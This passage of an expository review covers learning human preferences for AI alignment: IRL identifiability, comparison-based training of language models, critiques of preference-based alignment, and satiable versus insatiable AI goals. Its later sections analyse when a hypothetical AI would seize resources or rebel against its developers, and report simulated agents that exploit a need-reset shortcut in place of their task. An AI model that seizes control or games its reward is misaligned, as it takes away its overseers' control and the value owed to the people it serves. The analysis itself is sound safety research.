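Armstrong agreed that a few assumptions rule out many explanations, including all the absurd ones in his post, but denied that the remaining explanations are all safe. Another participant pointed out how a plausible assumption could go wrong. A machine might assume that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. If people were unknowingly making some disaster more likely, the machine would then have to infer that they wanted the disaster.

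People can infer what others want, and they often agree about it. Because their theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann reason that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them will be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data. Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because speech is also behaviour, and a machine that listens to a woman's plans has to assume that she usually means what she says.

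### Putting known biases into the model

The simplest way to add an assumption is to tell the machine which biases to look for. In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman published a method that infers a person's preferences together with any false beliefs or present bias. In one example, a person looks for somewhere to eat in a neighbourhood with doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. Someone who sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in may have wanted the café all along. Someone who takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shops may be protecting herself from temptation. An observer who assumed perfect planning could explain her detour only by supposing that she liked the longer street. Human participants given similar stories also explained the choices by false beliefs or temptation.

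Rohin Shah and colleagues tested in 2019 whether a machine could learn people's biases itself. They trained a neural network as the planner, using simulated people with various biases. They still had to assume either that they knew the true rewards in some of the tasks or that people were close to rational. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned much less accurately than an exact method, and this loss was far larger than the gain from learning the planner.

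Even a correct description of a bias leaves some ambiguity about what a person wants. A woman who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may be present-biased, or she may have rent to pay tonight. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) characterises exactly which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart when people discount the future in ways such as Ainslie's hyperbola. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses ambiguous rewards and mistaken models of people, and concludes that the analysis stays largely the same when the observer already knows something about the reward.

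Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2022 that a tiny error in a model of someone's behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the reward inferred from it. For example, under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who takes the worse of two options once in 1,000 choices values the better one 6.9 units more. If she takes it once in 100,000, the difference is 11.5, although only about one choice in a thousand has changed. Hong and colleagues also found conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Under those conditions, better psychology reliably gives better inferences.

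Biases can even help an observer who understands them infer what people want, as Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan reported in 2021. Suppose a woman gives later benefits only 0.7 of their full weight. If she waits for a later benefit, the observer can infer that it is worth at least 1.43 times the immediate one to her. The same choice by someone without present bias would show only that the later benefit was worth more. If she doesn't wait, the observer learns less from her than from the unbiased person. In their simulations, an observer who correctly modelled some biases could learn more than he would from a perfectly rational person. But mistaking a systematic bias for random error could be worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether.

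Work since then has relaxed the assumption that people know their own preferences from the start. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries many kinds of film before learning that she likes thrillers best. If an observer knows only that her choices become nearly optimal on average, he can learn to recommend the best option by copying her latest choice. He cannot always learn how much better it is than the others, because someone who ends up watching only thrillers might like comedies almost as much or hate them. If her choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, and he knows β, he can infer the size of the gap from how often she still picks comedies. These results are mathematical and assume that her reward function stays fixed while she learns about it, so they don't cover someone whose tastes change as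 she watches.

Other researchers model the shortcuts people use. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models a person who first simplifies each feature of two options and then combines the results. In earlier interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, some people had considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. A model that adds a fixed amount for each dependent would misdescribe them. The new models predicted choices between patients at least as accurately as older ones, and showed which simplifications people had used. Designers would still have to decide whether a machine should imitate a simplification or correct it. Some of the people interviewed also counted how many features favoured each patient, the same rule that made the flat-hunter's preferences circular.

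### Training language models on comparisons

Developers of language models use a simpler version of the same idea. People compare two answers to the same question, and the developers fit a reward to each answer using a formula from 1952 by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. As Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, set it out, the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z is

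P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

where r is the reward. This is the Boltzmann model with two options and a β of 1. The developers choose the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most likely, then train the language model to give answers with high rewards. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model from the comparisons without fitting a separate reward first.

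The formula cannot represent a cycle. Suppose people compare three answers in pairs, 100 times per pair, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 70 times each. The best-fitting rewards are those for which the formula predicts each answer's actual number of wins. Each answer won 100 times in total, 70 in one pairing and 30 in the other. Only equal rewards predict 100 wins for every answer, and they predict 50 wins for each answer in each pairing. The fitted formula therefore predicts 50 per cent for every comparison, as if people had answered at random, and more comparisons would not help.

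The result is worse if nobody compares A with C. The formula then fits the other two pairs perfectly, with odds of 7 to 3 for each. Multiplying these gives odds of 49 to 9, so the formula predicts that A will beat C 84 per cent of the time. The true figure is 30 per cent.

No mixture of consistent raters could produce a 70 per cent cycle, because 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1 that Regenwetter and colleagues used. But three equal groups of raters, each with one of the flat-hunter's three rankings, would produce a 67 per cent cycle, and the rewards would again be equal. Since few individuals seem to have cyclic preferences, disagreement between people is probably the more likely source of cycles in such data.

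Training a model on a comparison can also make it less likely to give the preferred answer. Bareilles and colleagues trained six versions of Meta's Llama models and found that the preferred answer's score sometimes fell. They prove that, under mild conditions, adding a little weight to a comparison never narrows the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. But both can become less likely as answers outside the comparison become more likely. For example, the probabilities of the preferred answer, the rejected answer and everything else might go from 40, 40 and 20 per cent to 30, 10 and 60 per cent. The preferred answer is now three times as likely as the rejected one, but the model gives it less often than before.

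### Training that allows for cycles or loss aversion

In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed training a model to predict how often any answer beats any other, instead of fitting a reward to each answer. They then look for a mixture of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time. They call this Nash learning, after the mathematician John Nash's idea of an equilibrium between players.

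An uneven cycle shows how this differs from the usual method. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 90 per cent of the time, B to C 60 per cent and C to A 60 per cent. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A the highest reward because it wins most often overall. A language model that maximised this reward would always answer A, even though people prefer C to A. The equilibrium mixture gives C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth each. Against this mixture, each answer wins half its comparisons.

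This compromise is appealing if the cycle comes from groups of people who disagree, but it is harder to defend for one person. If her cycle comes from careless choices, the method reproduces her mistakes, and if she compares the answers on different features each time, she may not want a random draw.

Other developers have built findings about human bias into training. In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO, a method named after Kahneman and Tversky that only needs people to mark single answers as good or bad. It compares each answer's score with a reference point, gives changes far from that point less weight, and lets bad answers count for more than good ones. In their tests it matched or beat methods trained on comparisons between answers.

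That success is weak evidence that the people who judged the answers were loss-averse. Developers can set the weights on good and bad answers to make up for having more of one than the other, and a loss function may work well for purely mathematical reasons. KTO also uses prospect theory to train a language model to produce answers that a person with biases would value, whereas Wakker used the theory to correct for those biases.

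### When people keep watching things they don't value

Online platforms collect far more data about what people do than about what they think of it. In a paper first released in 2022, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed why even a platform whose only aim was to benefit its users could be misled by how long they stay. In their model, each user has an impulsive side, which goes on to the next item whenever it looks tempting, and a reflective side, which considers whether continuing is worth the time.

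An invented example with three feeds shows the difficulty. Watching a clip takes time that would otherwise be worth 3 to the user.

| Feed | Value of each clip | Clips per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good clips, and she stops when she means to | 4.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Weaker clips, but each makes the next one tempting | 3.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Good clips, and enough of them to fill ten slots | 4.0 | 10 | 10 |

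Compared with the first feed, the second doubles the number of clips she watches but cuts her benefit by more than half, while the third doubles both. A platform that counts only clips can't tell these changes apart. It also can't rely on her leaving, because the second feed is still better for her than nothing, so she keeps opening it.

The model does not show how common the second kind of feed is, but a 2025 study of Twitter provides some evidence. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts the site's engagement-based algorithm selected for users with the latest posts from accounts those users followed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose, and those posts tended to make them feel worse about their political opponents. Clicks may have measured what Berridge and Robinson call "wanting" more closely than what users liked or approved of.

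### Telling an AI agent what to do, or showing it

If behaviour can mislead, a person might do better to explain her preferences in words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches for choices between lotteries. Each of their 267 American participants first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Each participant's bonus depended on one of the choices she or an agent made, so she had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

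The researchers gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy her written instructions. They counted how many of her new choices each copy predicted correctly. They had not told participants about this test, so nobody had a reason to make her new choices match her instructions.

| What the AI agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
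| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Her choices in two easy problems | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between choices and instructions was statistically reliable but small, less than half a question out of 13. Two choices were enough to match a participant's instructions if they came from difficult problems or problems designed to reveal Allais-type patterns. A standard expected-utility model fitted to the 13 choices did as well as the AI agent, at 75 per cent.

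The instructions that Claude wrote did almost as well as the choices, so words can evidently convey most of the information. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as the participants'. Participants tended to write about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value".

The choices predicted better for 46 per cent of participants, the instructions for 28 per cent, and the rest did equally well with either. Choices had a larger advantage for people who showed more Allais-type patterns, because each extra pattern lowered the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 percentage points and the accuracy of the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have preferences with more parts to describe. Few participants knew which approach suited them. When one of the two agents was better and participants had to pick between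 them, 56 per cent picked the better one, which was not reliably more than half.

This experiment measures how well an agent predicts a person's choices, which can differ from how well it serves her. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average payment" and then chooses a safer lottery because she misjudged the average. An agent that follows her instructions would be marked wrong on that question. But she might prefer the agent's choice if, like many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants, she would rather correct her choice than her rule. If she stood by her choice, the agent would have served her badly.

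Ellis and Huang found that when a person's past choices conflicted with their written instructions, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. A woman who has always taken gambles but writes that she now wants to be careful may therefore get a different answer depending on which model she uses.

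## Whether AI systems should aim at human preferences, 2014 to 2026

Even if an AI system could predict every choice a person would make, its designers would still have to decide whether it should help her get what she chooses. Many AI researchers say it should satisfy her preferences. Critics answer that preferences come from deeper values, and that AI systems can change the preferences they are meant to satisfy. Researchers also disagree about AI systems' own goals, particularly whether a system that can have enough of something is safer than one that always gains from more.

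### The case for preferences

One argument for aiming at people's preferences is that it respects their own judgement. If a man prefers butter to margarine, a shopping assistant can buy him butter without a theory of what is good for him, whereas an assistant that pursued his health might overrule him every week.

Preferences are also easier to measure than values. Developers can collect thousands of comparisons between answers, fit a reward to them and check how well it predicts new comparisons. According to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI, 2026), most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that a system that follows people's preferences will also follow their values.

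Stuart Russell, who helped found inverse reinforcement learning, added a safeguard in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, but should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from people's behaviour. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a flight is worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Booking the flight without asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If the assistant asks first and the user always answers correctly, it books only when the flight is good for her. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 6, so the assistant's uncertainty gives it a reason to let her stop it.

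The assistant has less reason to ask her if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, asking is worth only 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 4 = 3.5. If she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, the assistant would serve her better by ignoring her. It also has no reason to ask once it is certain that the flight is good, even if it is mistaken. The safeguard therefore depends on how the machine models human error, and behaviour alone cannot confirm that the model is right.

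### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this general approach "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

1. People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
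3. An AI system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences.
4. An AI system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

They argue against all four. Their case against the first rests partly on well-known evidence of framing effects, loss aversion and missing preferences, but they also object that a reward function scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. If someone promises on Monday to water a neighbour's plants, watering them on Tuesday keeps the promise, but Tuesday's score can't reflect this unless the machine's description of Tuesday includes the promise. A utility function that ranks whole histories avoids this problem, but it can fit almost any behaviour.

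A ranking also leaves out a person's reasons. Suppose two friends both prefer the train to the plane, one because she is afraid of flying and the other because of the emissions. If an airline introduces a plane without emissions, only the second friend might switch. An observer who knows only their rankings can't predict this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such choices in three steps. The person judges each option by separate values, such as safety and emissions, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't finish weighing them. Their example is someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom.

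Against the second thesis, they point out that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid money pumps, as the graduate undecided between law and music could. Maximising expected utility can also take more computation than any real agent has. And we learn little about a system from knowing that it maximises some utility function, since even a system that does nothing can be described that way.

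Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think it can be dangerous for an AI system to rank all outcomes against each other. Suppose an assistant scores 1 for each easy request it fulfils and 0.5 for each hard one, and maximises the total. It can then score higher by steering its user towards easy requests. They propose that an assistant should instead rank outcomes only within a given sequence of requests. It would prefer a good answer to a bad one, but would have no preference between a day of easy requests and a day of hard ones. They concede that it is unclear how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

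Against the third thesis, they argue that a person's preferences change over time and conflict between contexts, so there may be no single set for a system to match. Expected utility theory doesn't solve this, because it describes how to satisfy preferences but not which ones are worth satisfying. Against the fourth, they argue that adding up preferences may not identify what is acceptable. If 90 people would each gain 1 from a cruel joke and 10 would each lose 5, the joke produces a net gain of 40.

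Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards for its role, negotiated by everyone affected. A system with a narrow task should meet the criteria for that task, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. For example, a pupil might prefer a tutoring system that writes his essays, but a good tutor would help him write them himself.

### Richer values and changing preferences

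*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI systems and institutions "thick models of value". Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "honest" does. A thick model would record why a person values something and how her values support one another. It would also separate values from cravings, fads and social pressure. For example, it would distinguish putting a career before friends out of ambition from doing so under pressure from family.

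In one example from Edelman and colleagues, a user asks an AI assistant about health, and the assistant clarifies that she wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. They also criticise the written principles that some developers give to language models, because plain text doesn't specify what a value is or how to reason from it. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

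Other researchers focus more on how preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers usually fix the training signal when they collect people's judgements. The finished model then keeps aiming at those judgements while its users and the world change.

Developers could update the snapshot, but a system that influences people's preferences may then get credit for changing them. Suppose a listener rates jazz at 6 and pop at 4, and a music service plays her pop for a month, after which she rates pop at 8. The service chose badly by her old ratings but well by her new ones. If it always followed her old ratings, it could never help her discover new music, but if it followed only her new ones, it could succeed by teaching her to like whatever is cheapest to supply.

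Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore focus on governing how preferences develop. They distinguish four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They want any changes an AI system causes in these layers to be coherent, well informed and free of manipulation. The person should also endorse the changes on reflection and remain able to make her own choices. By that test, the listener's new taste is acceptable if she is glad of it and knows how it came about. However, the service could also influence what she endorses on reflection, so her later approval is not entirely independent evidence that the change was acceptable.

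*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is a critical review that only briefly outlines alternative theories. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback, found 576 later papers that cited them, and read 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Most of the 94 did not define values and used preferences in their place. Smart and colleagues also worry that developers are replacing human judges with AI models, which could leave people fewer ways to contest the values a system follows.

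All four starting papers were about learning from human feedback, so the papers that cited them were especially likely to rely on preferences. The review is good evidence about that influential line of research but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. It also covers only papers published up to 2024.

### When a person's choices conflict

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant on Sunday to block short videos after ten at night, then asks it to unblock them at eleven on Monday night. None of these papers discusses her case, but their principles suggest different responses.

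| Approach | What the assistant would probably do on Monday |
|---|---|
| Fit one reward to all her choices | Unblock the videos if she usually chooses to watch them |
| Russell's uncertain machine | Treat both requests as evidence, and ask her if it remains unsure |
| Role-based standards (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Do what a good assistant would, perhaps remind her of Sunday's request |
| Thick models of value (Edelman and colleagues) | Find out whether the videos serve something she values or only a craving |
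| Governing change (Kanwal and Tran) | Also consider how its response will affect what she wants in future |

Smart and colleagues would first want the developers to define "her values". The approaches overlap, since any of the last four could lead the assistant to ask her a question. They differ more if she answers, "I remember what I asked for, and I want the videos anyway." A machine that took her Monday self to be well informed would unblock the videos. Under a role-based standard, what the assistant should do depends on whether people have agreed that a good assistant should hold someone to an earlier plan.

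A defender of preferences can say that the critics define preference too narrowly. On Sunday the woman expressed a preference about Monday's choice, much as Ulysses did before he met the Sirens. People can also have preferences about keeping promises, being manipulated or how their tastes develop. Gaps in a person's ranking are a reason not to represent it with a single utility function, but a system could still respect the preferences she does have.

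The defender can add that a system should follow the preferences a person would have if she were calm and well informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone has to decide what counts as well informed, and preferences can't settle that. The objection is fair, but thick models have a similar problem, since someone has to decide which of her motives count as values. Negotiated standards have it too, because what people agree to depends partly on what they want. Still, agreeing to a standard is different from wanting the result, since a pupil can accept that an AI tutor shouldn't write his essays even while he wishes it would.

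The broader idea of preference is easier to defend as a target, but it loses much of what made preferences attractive. Developers can count clicks and comparisons, but they can't observe what a person would want if she were calm and fully informed. An assistant that acts on its estimate of that may overrule what she actually says.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Any goal that developers write down will probably omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one attribute can mean less of another.

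In their main example, a platform's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers tell the recommendation system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, because these are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

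| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | What the system maximises | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped, because revenue and quality are low and easy to raise. After the midpoint, it keeps taking resources from the other two attributes. The final step adds only 0.14 to the system's own goal and leaves the designers 1.86 worse off.

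Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its goal ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in its goal. This step assumes that more is always better under the robot's goal and that every attribute uses up resources. It does not use the assumption that the person always wants more.

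The argument also works if the robot's goal is only locally non-satiated, for the same reason that a locally non-satiated consumer spends her whole budget.

The final state isn't always bad for the person, because she may care so little about the omitted attributes that their decline is worth it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that her loss becomes arbitrarily large if a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

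The paper uses the person's increasing utility to explain why the first condition is plausible and what to do about it. It defines her sensitivity to an attribute as the utility she gains from a little more of it, divided by the resources it uses. Her sensitivity is always positive because she always wants more. The first condition holds if, among other things, her sensitivity to each attribute falls towards zero as she gets more of it.

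One remedy is to forbid the system to change anything its goal omits. In the example, diversity and well-being would stay at 7, leaving no resources to raise revenue or quality, so total utility would stay at 16. Another remedy is to keep revising the goal. If the designers tell the system to trade off only revenue and diversity and leave the rest unchanged, both go to 5 and the total rises to 18. If they then do the same for quality and well-being, the total reaches its maximum of 20.

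Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this combined method always leads to the best state in their model. It requires designers who know which attributes they care about most and least at each stage, and a robot that lets them revise its goal. A person whose answers depend on the wording of the question might choose the wrong attributes.

The designers could also give the system a goal that it can fully achieve, such as raising revenue and quality to 5 each, with no credit for more. It could then stop at the best point. But it would still have no reason to protect diversity, and the designers would need to know in advance that 5 was the right target.

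### Goals that resources can satisfy

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) distinguishes resource-satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can largely fulfil, from values that are not resource-satiable. He thinks some human values are resource-satiable. Hedonistic utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, is not, because it values one more happy mind equally whether ten or ten billion already exist.

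A value can be resource-satiable in this loose sense without having a satiation point. For example, 1 − e^(−x) keeps rising as x increases, but at five units it is already within 1 per cent of its ceiling. Suppose two AI systems each hold five units of a resource, and each can gamble its holdings with a 51 per cent chance of doubling them and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything.

| Utility function | Utility of 5 units | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
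|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 | Accept |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 0.993 | 0.51 × 0.99995 = 0.510 | Decline |

If someone offers the first system the same terms ten times in a row, it accepts until it loses. This gives it a 0.1 per cent chance of ending with 5,120 units and a 99.9 per cent chance of ending with nothing. The second system would not accept even once unless its chance of winning were more than 99.3 per cent.

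However, the second system is cautious only because it already has most of what it can get. With x units, it accepts a 51 per cent chance of doubling them if 0.51 × (1 + e^(−x)) is above 1, which means x is below about 0.04. If one unit is a galaxy, an AI system that controls only the Earth is far below that level, so it will gamble almost as readily as the first system.

### Does one endless want make the whole insatiable?

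*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI system with many goals is unlikely to be satisfied overall. It compares a person's desire for oxygen, which ends when she has enough, with her desire to make the world better, which may never end. If she has both desires, she is insatiable overall. An AI system with complicated goals would therefore have a use for all the resources in the universe if even one of those goals never ended.

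This is correct as a claim about satiation, for the same reason that one limitless desire was enough for Jevons. But an agent can be insatiable and still behave cautiously over a wide range. Suppose an AI system divides its resources between two goals. The x units it spends on the first are worth 1 − e^(−x), and each unit it spends on the second is worth 0.001. If it has five units, it spends them all on the first goal and declines a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of doubling them, just as it would without the second goal.

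The endless goal matters more as the system gets richer. Above about 24,300 units, the system accepts the gamble. With only five units, it would still risk them all for a 51 per cent chance of getting about 960 units. A system with only the first goal would refuse at those odds, however large the prize. The objection is therefore strongest for an AI system that is already very powerful or sees a chance to become so.

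If Anyone Builds It also argues that an AI system could keep using resources to make sure it had achieved even a simple goal. If its goal is for a car to be red, it can always check the paint again or build better defences around the car. Its utility is bounded, because the probability that the car is red cannot exceed 1, but the system is never satiated. A bound limits the risks that such a system will take, but doesn't stop it from taking resources when that is safe. The system with utility 1 − e^(−x) and five units can gain at most another 0.0067, so it would not accept more than a 0.67 per cent chance of losing everything. If people posed less risk to it than that, it would still take what they had. The website adds that even an AI system that could be fully satisfied might need a whole galaxy, or might destroy the Earth while gathering what it needed.

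Bostrom draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same mixture of goals. If human values are resource-satiable and an AI system has vast resources, giving those values some weight could be enough to fulfil them. He suggests combining two goals in the formula

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂,

where U₁ is the main goal, U₂ is a bounded goal between 0 and 1, γ sets the importance of the bounded goal, and ε is tiny. The formula applies when U₁ is not negative.

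Multiplying the goals rather than adding them makes a large difference. Suppose U₁ is the number of galaxies an AI system fills with paperclips, γ is 0.1, and giving x galaxies to people makes U₂ equal to 1 − e^(−x). With 100 billion galaxies, the system does best by giving people about 23. If it added 0.1 × U₂ to U₁ instead, it would give them none, because giving away the first galaxy would lower U₁ by 1 and add less than 0.1 in return. An insatiable system might therefore leave people plenty, but only if its developers had given it some concern for them and combined the goals in the right way.

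### Satisfying an AI system's cheap preferences

Bostrom's main proposal is to give an AI system a preference that other AI systems can satisfy using few resources, so that they can trade with it. The preference might be for advanced AI systems elsewhere in the universe to build a "cookie", such as a particular small data file. In exchange, the system would act partly on their behalf. The systems could not communicate, so each would have to predict what the others would do in return. Philosophers call this acausal trade. Bostrom hopes some of the other systems would have values friendly to humans. He offers the scheme as a fallback in case developers can't specify good values directly.

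In Bostrom's example, a paperclip maximiser has 100 billion galaxies, γ is 0.1, and U₂ is the fraction of distant AI systems that build a cookie. He writes that the maximiser would give up as many as a billion galaxies to raise this fraction by one percentage point. But his formula puts the maximum at about 100 million, because the change raises total utility by only 0.1 per cent. He then assumes that only 1 per cent of that value reaches the distant systems, that 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1 per cent of the weight in their decisions. People would get 1,000 galaxies by his figure and 100 by the corrected one, so the mistake does not affect his point.

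The idea of satisfying preferences that need few resources also applies without distant civilisations. Suppose an AI system wants a high number in a file, which its developers can easily write. They offer it five units in return for cooperating. Trying to seize control instead would get it 1,000 units if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. With utility 1 − e^(−x), it cooperates unless its chance of success is above 99.3 per cent. With utility x, it rebels if its chance is above 0.5 per cent. The offer is most useful if developers know that the system's preferences are nearly all of the first kind, where extra units soon add almost no utility, and it works only if the system trusts them to keep their promise.

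### Agents that were satisfied without solving the task

A system whose needs are met without work may also neglect its task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied this with small simulated agents whose reward was modelled on bodily needs, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. Each agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Its three needs, to see new views, pick things up and open doors, grew over time. Its drive was the sum of the squared needs, and it received a reward whenever the drive fell.

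Each need started at 0.5, so the drive started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Because the drive cannot fall below zero, an agent could earn at most 0.75 in total from relieving its needs. Some researchers have suggested that an AI system has less reason to exploit rewards that are bounded in this way. Metoyer tested the idea by giving some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero.

The table shows how many of 20 training runs learned the task in one version of the experiment.

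| What the agent was rewarded for | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| The task only | 11 |
| The task and relieving its needs | 20 |
| The same, with a free reset | 1 |
| The same, with a reset that cost 0.01 | 3 |
| The same, with a reset that cost 0.1 | 20 |

Across four versions, 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the reset and only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, all 20 runs succeeded without the reset and none of the 20 with it. Agents with the reset kept their needs low but rarely got past the door.

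On every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and still reaching the goal. The agents that used the reset earned about half that, so their behaviour was not the best response to a badly designed reward. The learning method failed to find the better behaviour, and the agents' actions stayed close to random. A free reset removes most of the reward for picking up the key and opening the door, which had guided the other agents towards the goal. But this can't fully explain the failure, because agents rewarded only for the task also lacked that guidance and did much better.

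These were simple agents in small grid worlds, trained with one standard method, so the results may not carry over to language models. Metoyer also reports that the experiments did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses he had recorded beforehand. One was that agents would keep using the reset, and failing the task, when using it carried a penalty of 0.1. The experiments do show that capping a reward is not enough to keep an agent working on its task, even when finishing the task would bring more reward.
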